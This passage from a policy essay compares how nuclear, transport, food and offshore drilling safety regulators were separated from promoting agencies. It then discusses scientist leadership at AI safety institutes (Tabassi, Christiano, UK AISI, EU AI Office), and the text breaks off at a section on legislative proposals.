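The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating it. The AEC also developed and produced nuclear weapons, according to *Governing Legislation*, a summary by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The AEC was not part of a department, so the conflict between promotion and regulation arose among its own divisions. The NRC's history of the period says that a growing number of critics in the 1960s considered the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment too weak.

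The conflict affected research as well as rules. A reactor that loses its cooling water needs an emergency system to flood the core before the fuel melts. The AEC's licensing staff wanted experiments to show that these systems would work, but the division that developed new reactors controlled the funding. Its director, Milton Shaw, cared most about the breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it uses. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water never reached the simulated core. Scientists from the government's Oak Ridge laboratory then testified at public hearings that they doubted the AEC's assumptions.

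Some researchers had apparently given up on the subject much earlier. *How Milton Shaw Blew Nuclear Safety* (2010), a post on the blog Nuclear Green by the son of an Oak Ridge chemist, says the chemist worked on reactor accidents from 1960 to 1964 and looked for another topic after seeing early signs of pressure from Shaw. A son's memoir is weak evidence, but it describes the kind of quiet avoidance that EPA scientists reported in 2018.

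In 1973 the AEC's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research from Shaw's control into its own division, and Shaw resigned. The move gave the researchers some distance from the reactor developers before Congress acted.

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the act divided the Atomic Energy Commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an energy research agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Both supporters and critics of nuclear power favored the separation. The 1973 oil embargo had also given the government a reason to put its energy research in one place, so safety wasn't the only motive.

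The act gave the NRC five commissioners and its own research office. It also required directors and responsible officers of nuclear companies to report defects to the NRC if they could create a substantial safety hazard, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*.

The NRC's regulators could now choose their own research questions. They sponsored experiments at a small working reactor in Idaho, which ran the first test of a major loss of coolant with nuclear fuel in December 1978. The core stayed cooler than computer models had predicted, which was good news for the industry. A month later, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary of a large reactor risk study begun by the AEC, after outside reviewers found that the summary described its results poorly. The industry had liked the study's reassuring conclusions, and an agency with a duty to promote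 nuclear power would have found it harder to disown them.

But the NRC owned no large laboratories. It mostly hired the same national laboratories as before, which now belonged to the agency that developed nuclear power. The NRC's research budget also shrank sharply after the early 1980s.

### Charges of capture and of excessive caution

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 was the first big test of the NRC. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. One would expect this if staff keep their jobs and habits when an agency gets a new name.

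Critics later accused the NRC of capture, meaning it served the industry it regulated. Their best example is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year for inspectors to look for cracks, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, so a formal conflict of mandates can't explain this decision.

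Other critics think the NRC is far too cautious. The first reactor to go from license application to operation entirely under the NRC began operating in 2023. High construction costs and slow growth in electricity demand explain much of this delay, and some companies canceled plants that the NRC would have allowed. Still, an agency with only a safety mission has a reason to be slow, because people are much more likely to blame it for an accident than for a plant that was never built.

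Both complaints can be true, because a regulator can be lenient with the owners of existing plants, whom it deals with every week, and demanding toward a new company with an unfamiliar design.

Congress responded to the complaints about caution with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. Some of this is a legitimate political choice about how much risk to accept, but it shows, fifty years after the separation, that a law separating an agency from an industry's promoters doesn't stop a later Congress or president from reintroducing the promoters' goals.

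### Accident investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the closest of these cases to an AI safety body, because it investigates and publishes but doesn't regulate. Congress created it in 1966 as part of the new Department of Transportation. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, so the board's investigators would sometimes have to blame another part of their own department.

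Congress intended the NTSB's five members to be independent and put the board in the Department of Transportation only for office services, personnel and budgeting. With fewer than 300 employees, the board seemed too small to need its own administrative services. State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives* puts the board's initial staff at 185.

The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that separated the board, explains why this arrangement failed. In October 1970, the head of the FAA and his deputy asked for a chance to revise accident reports before publication. They disliked an unreleased report that found the FAA partly responsible for a midair collision that killed more than 80 people. The board refused. The committee was appalled that anyone had asked, and thought sharing a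 department and a building had made the request seem reasonable.

In January 1971, the White House also sent the board a consultant, a former aide to a Republican senator. The board's chairman, John Reed, and an assistant secretary of transportation then looked for ways around the civil service rules to remove the executive director, a Democrat whose work Reed praised. After the executive director resigned, the former aide took over nearly the same job with the title of general manager. He had no background in aviation safety, and he told the investigators that the White House had sent him to "straighten the Board out". He tried and failed to change the definition of "probable cause", the board's formal finding about why an accident happened.

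The committee considered an incident in the spring of 1973 the most serious. The board was deciding whether its annual report should repeat an earlier warning that its place in the department made people doubt its independence. The department sent Reed a message that Republican members might be "disciplined" if the report repeated the warning.

The committee published letters from all five members, whose accounts don't fully agree. William Haley remembered a broader warning to avoid public criticism of the FAA. Isabel Burgess said Reed hadn't used the word "discipline" with her. Reed said he was told in a later call to ignore the threat. No member described anyone changing an accident report, and Haley, Burgess and a third member expressly denied that the department had pressured the board over its findings.

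The record shows attempts to control the board's staff and public statements, but no successful attempt to change a finding. The committee still thought these attempts justified separating the board, because it considered the appearance of independence as important as the reality.

The committee's Democratic majority had political reasons to publicize the Nixon administration's misconduct, and the report appeared less than two months after Nixon resigned. But the letters from members, including several Republicans, support the central facts.

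### How the board gained influence

In the final law, U.S. Congress declared that no agency could do this job properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of the government. The board became fully separate on April 1, 1975, and the law gave it more than a new address:

- Members serve for five years, and no more than three can belong to one party. The law names inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal.
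- At first two members had to have relevant technical backgrounds, and Congress raised this to three in 1982.
- The board sends its budget requests to Congress at the same time as to the president. No other agency may demand to review its testimony first.
- It must publish a report on each accident it investigates. Other agencies can help with an investigation but can't take part in deciding the probable cause.
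- It can enter accident sites, order tests and demand documents and testimony.

These provisions cover almost every form of pressure described in the committee's report. The rule on testimony, for example, prevents a department from quietly editing what the board tells Congress.

The NTSB still can't order an airline or railroad to do anything. It depends on recommendations, which TR News described in the 1990s as the focal point of the board's safety work. The board publishes the facts of an accident and its probable cause, then recommends a specific change, often to a regulator. The law requires the Transportation Secretary to answer in writing within 90 days; the Senate's bill would have allowed 60. The secretary can refuse but must give reasons publicly, so they will be on record if a similar accident happens.

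By the board's own count, recipients eventually adopt more than four-fifths of its recommendations. That figure is less impressive if many were easy to carry out or recipients would have made the changes anyway. Some important recommendations took decades to be adopted. From around 1970, the board called for systems that automatically stop trains before they collide, but Congress required them on many lines only in October 2008, a month after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. Legislators could then draw on advice the board had already published.

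Separation mainly gave the board protection for work it already did well. It's hard to show that it improved the investigations themselves. The Senate committee gave the board part of the credit for aviation's comparatively good safety record, but the board had earned that credit while it was still in the department. Independence didn't bring a lot of money either. The Senate's bill would have authorized $18 million for 1977, but U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-481* (1976) authorized $15.2 million.

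A fixed term and listed grounds for dismissal protect board members only if presidents respect them or courts enforce them. In May 2025 Trump removed Alvin Brown, the board's vice chairman, before his term ended, and Brown challenged the removal in court.

The public also already knows about the plane crashes the board investigates, so journalists and families expect a report and would notice if none appeared. AI testers lack this advantage because the public may not know that an unreleased model exists, let alone that a government has tested it. Even with all the NTSB's legal protections, an AI safety body would need a public list of its tests, or some substitute, before outsiders could notice a missing result.

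### Food safety after mad cow disease

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food supported farmers and the food industry, and also shared responsibility for food safety with other departments. In 1986 its scientists identified BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. Ministers spent years assuring people that British beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected humans, causing a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is also fatal.

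The government announced an inquiry under the judge Nicholas Phillips in December 1997, according to the BSE Inquiry's website, and Phillips reported in October 2000. He found that the ministry had not had a policy of favoring producers over consumers, although such favoritism was the obvious explanation. He also found that the government had not lied, because it sincerely believed the risk to people was remote.

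His criticisms were still serious. Ministers and officials worried so much about causing panic that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which he called a mistake. In the first half of 1987, the ministry restricted what its scientists could tell others about the disease. It was also slow to carry out decisions. According to the trade publication Just Food, he also found that the long process of appointing expert committees had delayed protective measures.

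Not everyone accepted that the ministry's two roles had done so little harm. Erik Millstone, a specialist in science policy, told the New Statesman that the ministry had spent too little on BSE research and avoided studies that might undermine its policies. The officials could still have been sincere, since people who commission no research on an unwelcome possibility can go on honestly believing that it's remote. An inquiry that looks for lies or deliberate favoritism could miss this.

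The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, six months before the Phillips inquiry reported on the problems the agency was meant to fix. Parliament made it a department without a minister in charge, run by a board and answerable to Parliament through health ministers. Its main protection was the right to publish its advice to ministers, so the public could find out if ministers ignored a warning.

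The agency used this openness almost at once. When the agriculture minister presented Phillips's report to Parliament, he passed on the agency chairman's advice that the report gave no immediate reason for new safety measures (Hansard, 2000). The advice was as reassuring as much of what ministers had said about beef in the past, but the chairman planned to discuss the question at a public meeting, where people could ask how he had reached his view.

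*Just Food* wrote after the inquiry that the agency was giving the independent, straightforward advice that had been missing during the crisis. The agency also took on subjects that food companies disliked, and published targets for cutting salt in processed food. Average salt consumption fell during the 2000s, although manufacturers' voluntary cooperation and changing tastes may have contributed.

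Tim Lang, a professor of food policy, saw weaknesses from the start and wrote in The Grocer that the agency's research budget needed "another zero added". With a small budget, the agency still depended on others to choose what to study, the same weakness Millstone had identified at the ministry. In another article, Lang argued that the Labour government had created the agency but otherwise kept many of its predecessor's basic food policies.

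The Independent called on the government to abolish the agriculture ministry altogether. The government did so in 2001, after an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, and merged most of the ministry's work into a new environment and rural affairs department, which still represented agriculture.

### What ministers took back

In 2010 a new coalition government moved nutrition policy in England from the Food Standards Agency to the Department of Health. The environment department took over most rules on labeling and food composition that didn't concern safety. The agency kept its right to publish but lost responsibility for some of the subjects it could usefully publish on. Ministers had no need to censor the agency's nutrition advice because their own officials now gave that advice.

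There was a reasonable case for the change. Nutrition involves choices about lifestyle and taxes that voters may want ministers to make, and the health department already worked on obesity. But the agency had also annoyed food companies with its campaign for traffic-light labels, which show at a glance whether a product is high in fat, sugar or salt, and it's hard to tell how much this influenced the decision.

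The new division of responsibilities caused trouble in 2013, when inspectors found horsemeat in products sold as beef. This could be treated as a safety problem for the agency or a labeling problem for the environment department. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reported that the 2010 split had confused local authorities and businesses about who was responsible. Separating functions can reduce conflicts of interest, but it may also leave no one clearly responsible for a fraud that involves both functions.

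### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and the well caused the largest marine oil spill in US history.

Critics blamed the mixture of duties, and an internal review board partly agreed, finding that developing oil and gas might have taken priority over protecting the environment. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service broken up on May 19, a month after the explosion and well before investigators had finished. Revenue collection went to a separate office. In October 2011, the department divided the remaining work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental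 Enforcement (BSEE).

The most detailed account of what happened next is *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. More than five years after the explosion, BSEE still used investigation procedures that predated it. They neither told investigators to plan their work nor explained how to gather and document evidence. The bureau also had no written criteria for choosing between a warning, a fine and an order to stop work, so its inspectors treated similar violations differently.

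BSEE knew about these problems. In 2012 it announced plans for a regulation to strengthen its investigations and enforcement, but dropped them the next year because other rules seemed more urgent. It also hired a consultant to assess its oversight in 2012 and to design enforcement tools in 2013. According to GAO, BSEE took no specific action on the assessment and didn't adopt the tools.

The bureau also reversed one of its own reforms, though neither the reform nor the reversal would have shown on the department's organization chart. In 2011, to give environmental problems more weight, it made the regional staff who checked environmental compliance report to a division chief at headquarters instead of their regional directors. In February 2015 it put these staff back under the regional directors, and GAO found no explanation for this in the planning documents.

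GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) reported that BSEE was still struggling with major projects, including a plan to inspect the riskiest facilities more often, and called for stronger commitment from its leaders. Frank Rusco, a GAO auditor, told Congress that BSEE had relied too much on outside consultants and too little on experienced inspectors. He also said it had made much progress overall since the disaster, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*.

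### Did the split address the wrong problem?

GAO's findings fit an argument that the officials who broke up the agency misread the cause of the disaster. Outdated procedures and missing enforcement criteria are problems of skill and management, and putting the revenue collectors under different leadership doesn't solve them. The review board had also found that only 55 inspectors covered about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. A regulator with so few inspectors would struggle wherever it was placed in government.

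Carrigan, whose statistical work challenges the usual account of conflicting mandates, makes a related argument about the Minerals Management Service. Congress and presidents of both parties wanted more offshore oil and the revenue it brought. On this view, the service did roughly what elected leaders asked, and those leaders could ask the same of a separate safety bureau.

The agency's ethics scandals don't fit the official diagnosis very well either. In the most notorious one, employees of a revenue office in Colorado, far from the Gulf's inspectors, accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with those companies' staff. Some inspectors in Louisiana also took gifts from the companies whose rigs they inspected, but they could have done that in a bureau that collected no revenue.

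The conflict between leasing and safety was real, though. A manager who needs to approve drilling permits quickly has a reason not to delay them with safety questions, and the 2011 division at least gave safety its own director. But that director remained under the Interior Secretary, who was still responsible for developing offshore oil. BSEE tightened its rules on controlling wells in 2016 under Barack Obama and loosened parts of them in 2019 under Donald Trump, although its place in the department had not changed.

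### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Governments rarely move an agency when things are going well, so the table lists what prompted each separation and what else changed at about the same time.

| Separation | What prompted it | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regulation, 1975 | Years of criticism; the energy crisis | Duty to report defects; safety research had moved in 1973 |
| Accident investigation, 1975 | Political interference | Stronger investigative powers; required replies to recommendations |
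| Food safety, 2000 | BSE and lost public trust | Public meetings; right to publish advice; a new government |
| Offshore drilling, 2010–11 | Deepwater Horizon | New drilling rules; higher inspection fees; close attention from Congress |

The food and drilling cases followed disasters, and disasters change behavior even without a reorganization. Companies become more careful because they have seen the damage an accident can do. Legislators hold hearings and approve budgets they would have rejected a year earlier, and good people apply for jobs that now seem important. If safety then improves, the agency's new placement may get credit for gains that came from greater caution or more funding.

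Chance can also make a useless reform look effective. Suppose an industry has a 10% risk of a major accident every year, and the government reorganizes its regulator after one. If the reorganization has no effect, the chance of avoiding another for the next five years is still 59% (0.9⁵). If it halves the risk, the chance is 77% (0.95⁵). Five years without a major accident are therefore only weak evidence that the reform worked.

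The accident investigation case avoids part of this problem because interference, rather than a single crash, prompted the separation. But the same law also gave the board new powers, so nobody can tell from the record how much of its later influence came from leaving the department and how much from the secretary's duty to answer its recommendations. A government could have imposed that duty without separating the board from the department.

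Smaller changes inside an agency might be better tests of how placement affects its work. The AEC moved its safety researchers to a new division in 1973 without waiting for Congress, and BSEE changed its environmental staff's reporting line twice in four years. Each change left most other things the same, so comparing violations found or experiments approved before and after it would reveal more about the effects of placement than the history of a new agency would. GAO warned that BSEE's 2015 reversal risked weakening oversight, but it didn't measure whether the staff then reported fewer problems.

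These cases also leave out agencies that governments considered separating but kept in their departments. Some of those must have improved after a scandal because they got a better director or a larger budget. Leaving them out makes it easy to overestimate what separation adds.

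## A working scientist as chief technology officer

A government can put a working scientist in charge of a safety body's technical work without moving the body. This person still does research or directly leads it, and usually has the title of chief technology officer or chief scientist. Whether this protects the science depends on what the officer can decide and who can overrule them.

### What the officer can decide

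Some of the officer's most important decisions look like technical details. Suppose an AI model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a certain cyberattack. If testers let it try ten times, they have a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. With fifty attempts, the chance is 92%. Whoever sets the number of attempts has a lot of influence over whether the body reports a dangerous capability, and few ministers would think to ask about that number.

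A model that fails at an attack 20 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A careful scientist would therefore write that the model failed 20 attempts. A press office might prefer to say that the model can't carry out the attack, which is simpler and more reassuring but may be false.

The officer can have much less say over the research agenda. According to *Intersections of AI Work at NIST*, a presentation by NIST's director (Locascio, 2024), a presidential memorandum gave the US center 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release and issue detailed guidance to developers. A chief technology officer could decide how to run those tests but couldn't postpone them for a year to improve the methods.

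An officer with line authority can give staff instructions, while an adviser can only try to persuade them or their boss. A post's title doesn't always show which of the two it is.

| Decision | With line authority | As an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Assigns staff and computing power | Suggests questions |
| Test methods | Sets the procedure | Comments on the procedure |
| Technical hiring | Chooses candidates, within the host's pay rules | Recommends candidates |
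| Wording of findings | Approves the text before it leaves the team | Comments on drafts |
| A withheld finding | Can refuse to approve a misleading substitute | Can object, but has nothing to withhold |

Neither an adviser nor a full-time officer can normally force the host organisation to publish. An adviser may be freer to complain in public, especially a professor who works for the government two days a week and would lose little by resigning. A full-time officer has more control over the work but would lose more by resigning.

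### Elham Tabassi at the US center

In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elham Tabassi the US center's first chief technology officer and Elizabeth Kelly its first director. Tabassi had joined NIST in 1999 and worked on computer vision and biometrics, according to *Elham Tabassi*, a profile by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She was the main designer of a NIST algorithm that rates the quality of fingerprint images. Brookings (2025) says the algorithm is now a global standard.

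Tabassi was also the lead author of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which her team was finishing when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In Washington AI Network's *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (2024), she said her team asked outside experts whether the framework was already out of date. They answered that it was still relevant but needed additional advice on generative AI. She said NIST then opened a working group to the public, and more than 2,000 people volunteered.

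The framework defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and its consequences, which can be good as well as bad. This definition also covers the risk of not using AI, which made the framework easier to defend to an administration or company that worried about slowing innovation. Tabassi gave the example of NIST's early face recognition tests, in which the software failed if people weren't looking straight at the camera. Measuring the failure showed developers what to fix.

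Kelly, by contrast, had degrees in law and social policy, had helped start a company, and came to the center from the White House, where she had worked on Biden's AI executive order. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly was responsible for management, oversight and coordination with the rest of the government, while Tabassi would lead "key technical programs" and shape research, guidance and model evaluations. On paper, Kelly had authority over all of the work, including the part over which Tabassi had line authority.

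This division became less clear within months. In April, Raimondo added a head of AI safety to design and conduct tests of frontier models, and a "chief vision officer" to shape the center's strategy. Testing and strategy are two of the main things a chief technology officer might expect to decide.

Tabassi remained NIST's chief AI adviser, and most of the work she described in public belonged to NIST's wider AI program. In the May interview she promoted a contest in which some entrants build software that writes convincing text and others build software that tries to detect it. She also discussed four draft guidance documents that NIST had published in response to Biden's order.

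By June the two women were presenting separate units to NIST's outside advisory committee. Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024) covered the risk framework, standards and a new evaluation program called ARIA. Kelly covered frontier models and their dangerous capabilities. NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, June 11, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024) give Tabassi's title as chief AI adviser and don't mention the chief technology officer post. In October, Locascio still described the lab and the center as separate pillars of NIST's work on AI.

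It isn't clear when Tabassi stopped being chief technology officer. She may have left the post by the summer of 2024, or kept the title while spending most of her time on the lab. When the Brookings Institution, a think tank, announced on January 30, 2025 that she would lead its AI program from March 10, it described her as NIST's chief AI adviser and did not mention the center. Kelly left in February, according to the South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course* (2025). There is no sign that anyone succeeded Tabassi as chief technology officer.

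Tabassi's comments in the 2024 interview suggest what she thinks a technical agency should do. She said NIST has no "preconceived answers", doesn't regulate or certify anything, and relies on outsiders because its own staff don't know everything. She also said that AI was changing much faster than evaluation, standards or policy, so the agency should publish imperfect answers and revise them.

According to Brookings' *Elham Tabassi*, her research there is about preparing people and society for a future with AI. Four days after she started, Brookings published *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), which called for a permanent testing agency staffed by "well-compensated, nonpartisan technical experts". Brookings attributes the views in its publications only to their authors, so this commentary isn't evidence of Tabassi's views.

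Her case is therefore a weak test of what a scientist can do as chief technology officer. She had 25 years of experience at NIST and a strong record in measurement, but someone else soon took over the center's tests of frontier models.

### Paul Christiano and the objections at NIST

That job went to Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety. He had led a team at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind people prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align future AI systems with human interests, and started the testing project that became METR.

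A month before the announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over his possible appointment. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, would compromise the center's objectivity. Many effective altruists consider the risk of an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. The staff were also reportedly angry that Raimondo had chosen him herself and that the hiring had been rushed.

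This account relies on two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", and VentureBeat doesn't say whether they worked at NIST. The article includes no comment from Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano. It describes threats to resign rather than resignations, and doesn't give the number of people involved. It is good evidence that somebody close to NIST was unhappy, but it doesn't show that most of the staff were.

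The reported disagreement, whatever its size, makes scientific sense. ARIA, the evaluation program Tabassi presented in June, would test AI systems in the laboratory, attack them to find weaknesses and then study them in use. A researcher can measure a hiring tool's error rate from thousands of real cases, but there is no such record of AI models helping people build biological weapons, so Christiano's tests had to estimate the danger of something that had not happened. It would be reasonable for a measurement scientist to consider such estimates too speculative, and for an AI safety researcher to reply that waiting for real cases would defeat the purpose of the tests.

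Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive about testing "hypothetical risks", and that it would be a shame if the appointment drove any of them away. But he also called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the tasks in Biden's order, which included work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Biden had already chosen this subject, so Christiano didn't have to impose it on NIST.

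His supporters included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, who told Axios that he was exactly the caliber of expert the center needed (*Biden administration taps top AI talent*, 2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* confirmed that he would focus on capabilities that could threaten national security.

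The dispute shows that "appoint a scientist" is incomplete advice. Tabassi and Christiano were both accomplished researchers, but they had learned in their fields to worry about different things and trust different kinds of evidence. Giving them separate units may have reduced the friction, but it may also have given the measurement scientists fewer chances to question the frontier tests, where their skepticism would have been useful.

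### Senior scientists in London and Brussels

UK AISI has divided the technical leadership differently, between a chief technology officer and a chief scientist, who in 2025 were Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving. Leung has an Oxford doctorate, but her research was on AI governance, which she had also worked on at OpenAI. Irving had led safety research at Google DeepMind after working at OpenAI. He is therefore closer to the usual idea of a working scientist, although people often associate that idea with Leung's title.

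Leung also became Prime Minister Keir Starmer's AI adviser in 2025 while keeping her job at the institute. This gave the institute's technical staff a direct route to the prime minister. But it is harder for an officer who advises on AI policy to judge its results from the outside, and a company might wonder which job she was doing when she asked for access to a model.

The European Commission gave the AI Office's senior scientist the title of lead scientific adviser. The adviser is supposed to ensure the quality of the office's work on evaluating models, but heads of unit manage most of the staff. During its first months without an adviser, the office could still write codes and prepare for enforcement, which would have been much harder if the adviser's job had included control of the testing.

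The EU also gives outside scientists a formal role. Under the AI Act, a panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then use its legal powers to investigate. The experts can't order it to do so, but an alert would make it harder for officials to claim later that they hadn't been warned.

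### Do experts make better leaders?

The best-known research on this question is by Amanda Goodall, a leadership researcher at a London business school. Her 2009 study of 55 British research universities compared how often other scholars had cited each university's leader with how well the university later did in national research assessments. Universities with more highly cited leaders improved more.

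Goodall also interviewed 26 university heads in Britain and the United States about why this might happen. They suggested that academics find a fellow scholar more credible, and that a good researcher is better at recognizing good research and sets a higher standard for new appointments. Choosing such a leader also shows the staff what the university values. All of these reasons could apply to a team of AI testers.

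Her 2011 hospital study covered the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. Goodall traced the careers of the 300 chief executives and sorted them into physicians and professional managers. Hospitals led by physicians had quality scores about 25% higher, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

Goodall acknowledged another possible explanation, which is that excellent hospitals were more likely to choose physicians as leaders. The hospital study couldn't rule this out because it compared hospitals at a single time. Suppose half of 100 hospitals are excellent and leaders have no effect on quality. If 60% of the excellent hospitals choose a physician but only 30% of the others do, then 67% of physician-led hospitals will be excellent, compared with 36% of the rest.

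The quality scores are also a problem, because about a third of each score came from a survey that asked specialist doctors to name the best hospitals, and doctors may think more highly of a hospital run by a doctor. The university study is stronger because it measured the leader first and the improvement afterwards. But a university that has decided to improve its research will probably hire many other good scholars as well as a famous one to lead it, so some of the improvement is due to that decision.

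Both studies are about chief executives, so they support making a scientist the director of an AI safety body more than making one the second-in-command. They also provide little evidence about political independence, because a hospital can treat patients very well under a leader who would never contradict a minister.

In Lewis's study of American federal programs, experience in the bureau seemed to matter more than advanced degrees. Tabassi's years at NIST might therefore have been a better qualification for a government post than a more famous scientist's publications.

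### Chief scientific advisers in British ministries

British ministries have long had scientists as advisers. Most have a chief scientific adviser, often a professor who joins for about three years and keeps some connection to a university. The adviser is supposed to challenge the evidence behind policies and help the ministry find experts.

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee reviewed these posts in 2012 and found that their influence varied widely between departments. It wanted advisers to come from outside the civil service, have direct access to ministers, sit on departmental boards and control some research money. The committee relied mainly on testimony from advisers, officials and other scientists, so its review shows what experienced people thought made an adviser effective. It didn't measure whether departments with stronger advisers made better decisions.

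The committee's recommendations would move an adviser closer to line authority. An adviser with a small budget can commission a study that officials would rather avoid, and one who sits on the board hears about a policy before the minister announces it. Without either, an adviser can give excellent advice too late to affect the policy.

In a better-known British case from 2009, the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who chaired the government's advisory council on drugs, after Nutt publicly argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than some illegal drugs, including cannabis, ecstasy and LSD. Several other members resigned in protest. The government then published principles that recognized advisers' academic freedom, but it didn't reinstate Nutt. He kept his university post and went on making the same argument, which a full-time government scientist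 would have found much harder.

### Is it worth appointing a scientist?

Credibility is probably the strongest reason to appoint a working scientist as chief technology officer. If a company's engineers say that a test was badly designed, a scientist can answer them in detail and recognize when the engineers are right. But a scientist's credibility is mostly limited to their own field. Christiano's record would have impressed AI companies more than it reportedly impressed NIST's staff. Tabassi was highly regarded in measurement and standards but had not spent her career building large language models.

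A well-known scientist can also attract others. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Kelly said that the center was recruiting top researchers from MIT and Stanford, and she cited Christiano's work on human feedback as evidence of her team's quality. She was a director praising her own staff, but it's plausible that researchers will accept lower pay to work with someone they admire. Job security and some freedom in the work also matter, as Gailmard and Patty's model predicts, and a famous colleague is less of an attraction if politicians can remove that colleague at short notice.

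The argument that good methods outlast ministers has mixed support. The AI Risk Management Framework survived the change of government in 2025, but that July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Tabassi's fingerprint algorithm attracted no such attention. Methods last longest when many people depend on them and no politician has a reason to dislike them. Politicians will have a reason to dislike some tests of frontier models, because those tests can show that an important American product is dangerous.

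Critics often say that scientist-leaders have weak political skills. The US center's original arrangement sensibly addressed this by pairing Kelly, who knew the White House, with Tabassi, who knew the laboratory. But it depended on both of them, and both were leaving within a few weeks of Trump's return to office. Political skill may also be of little use once the politicians change. Kelly's close connection to Biden's executive order helped her in 2024 but must have been a disadvantage after Trump revoked it.

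Ties to companies are harder to avoid, because much of the experience needed to test frontier models comes from building them. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and the center signed a testing agreement with OpenAI four months after his appointment. A government could bar officers from working on a former employer's models and require them to sell their shares. But in a field this small, banning hires from these companies would exclude many of the best candidates. A ban could also become a pretext for removing someone for political reasons, a suspicion that Collin Burns's brief directorship has already raised.

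Another risk is that one group of researchers will set the agenda in several countries at once. In 2018 Irving and Christiano published a paper with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, on "debate", a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Six years later Irving and Christiano were senior scientists in the British and American safety bodies, both of which tested Anthropic's models. Nothing suggests that either man favored Anthropic. But people who have worked together tend to share assumptions about which risks are serious and which experiments are convincing, so agreement between the two bodies would be less reassuring than agreement between strangers. Reviewers from other traditions, including the measurement scientists who reportedly objected to Christiano, could help catch shared mistakes.

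The most serious objection is that a chief technology officer has little power if the government removes or bypasses the director. The officer can protect the team's methods, but someone more senior usually decides what to publish. A director's scientific background doesn't guarantee publication either. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, was directing the US center when officials reportedly halted its public model reviews, and there is no public sign that he objected.

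A working scientist might have been more willing to protest than an experienced research manager like Fall, because researchers' reputations depend on publishing and they can usually find other jobs. Allen Astin's case suggests that protest works best when colleagues are also ready to leave and the government needs them for other work. A chief technology officer who has hired the team and knows its work can more easily find out whether its members would leave.

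## Proposals to fix or change the placement in law

Lasting protection for an AI safety body has to come from legislation, because scientists can't give themselves job security or the right to publish. Members of the US Congress have proposed laws that would put AI testing or its oversight in NIST, a new Commerce Department office, the NSA or the Energy Department. None had passed by the start of December 2026. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so any that haven't passed before January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced under the new Democratic majorities.

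### Keeping the center at NIST

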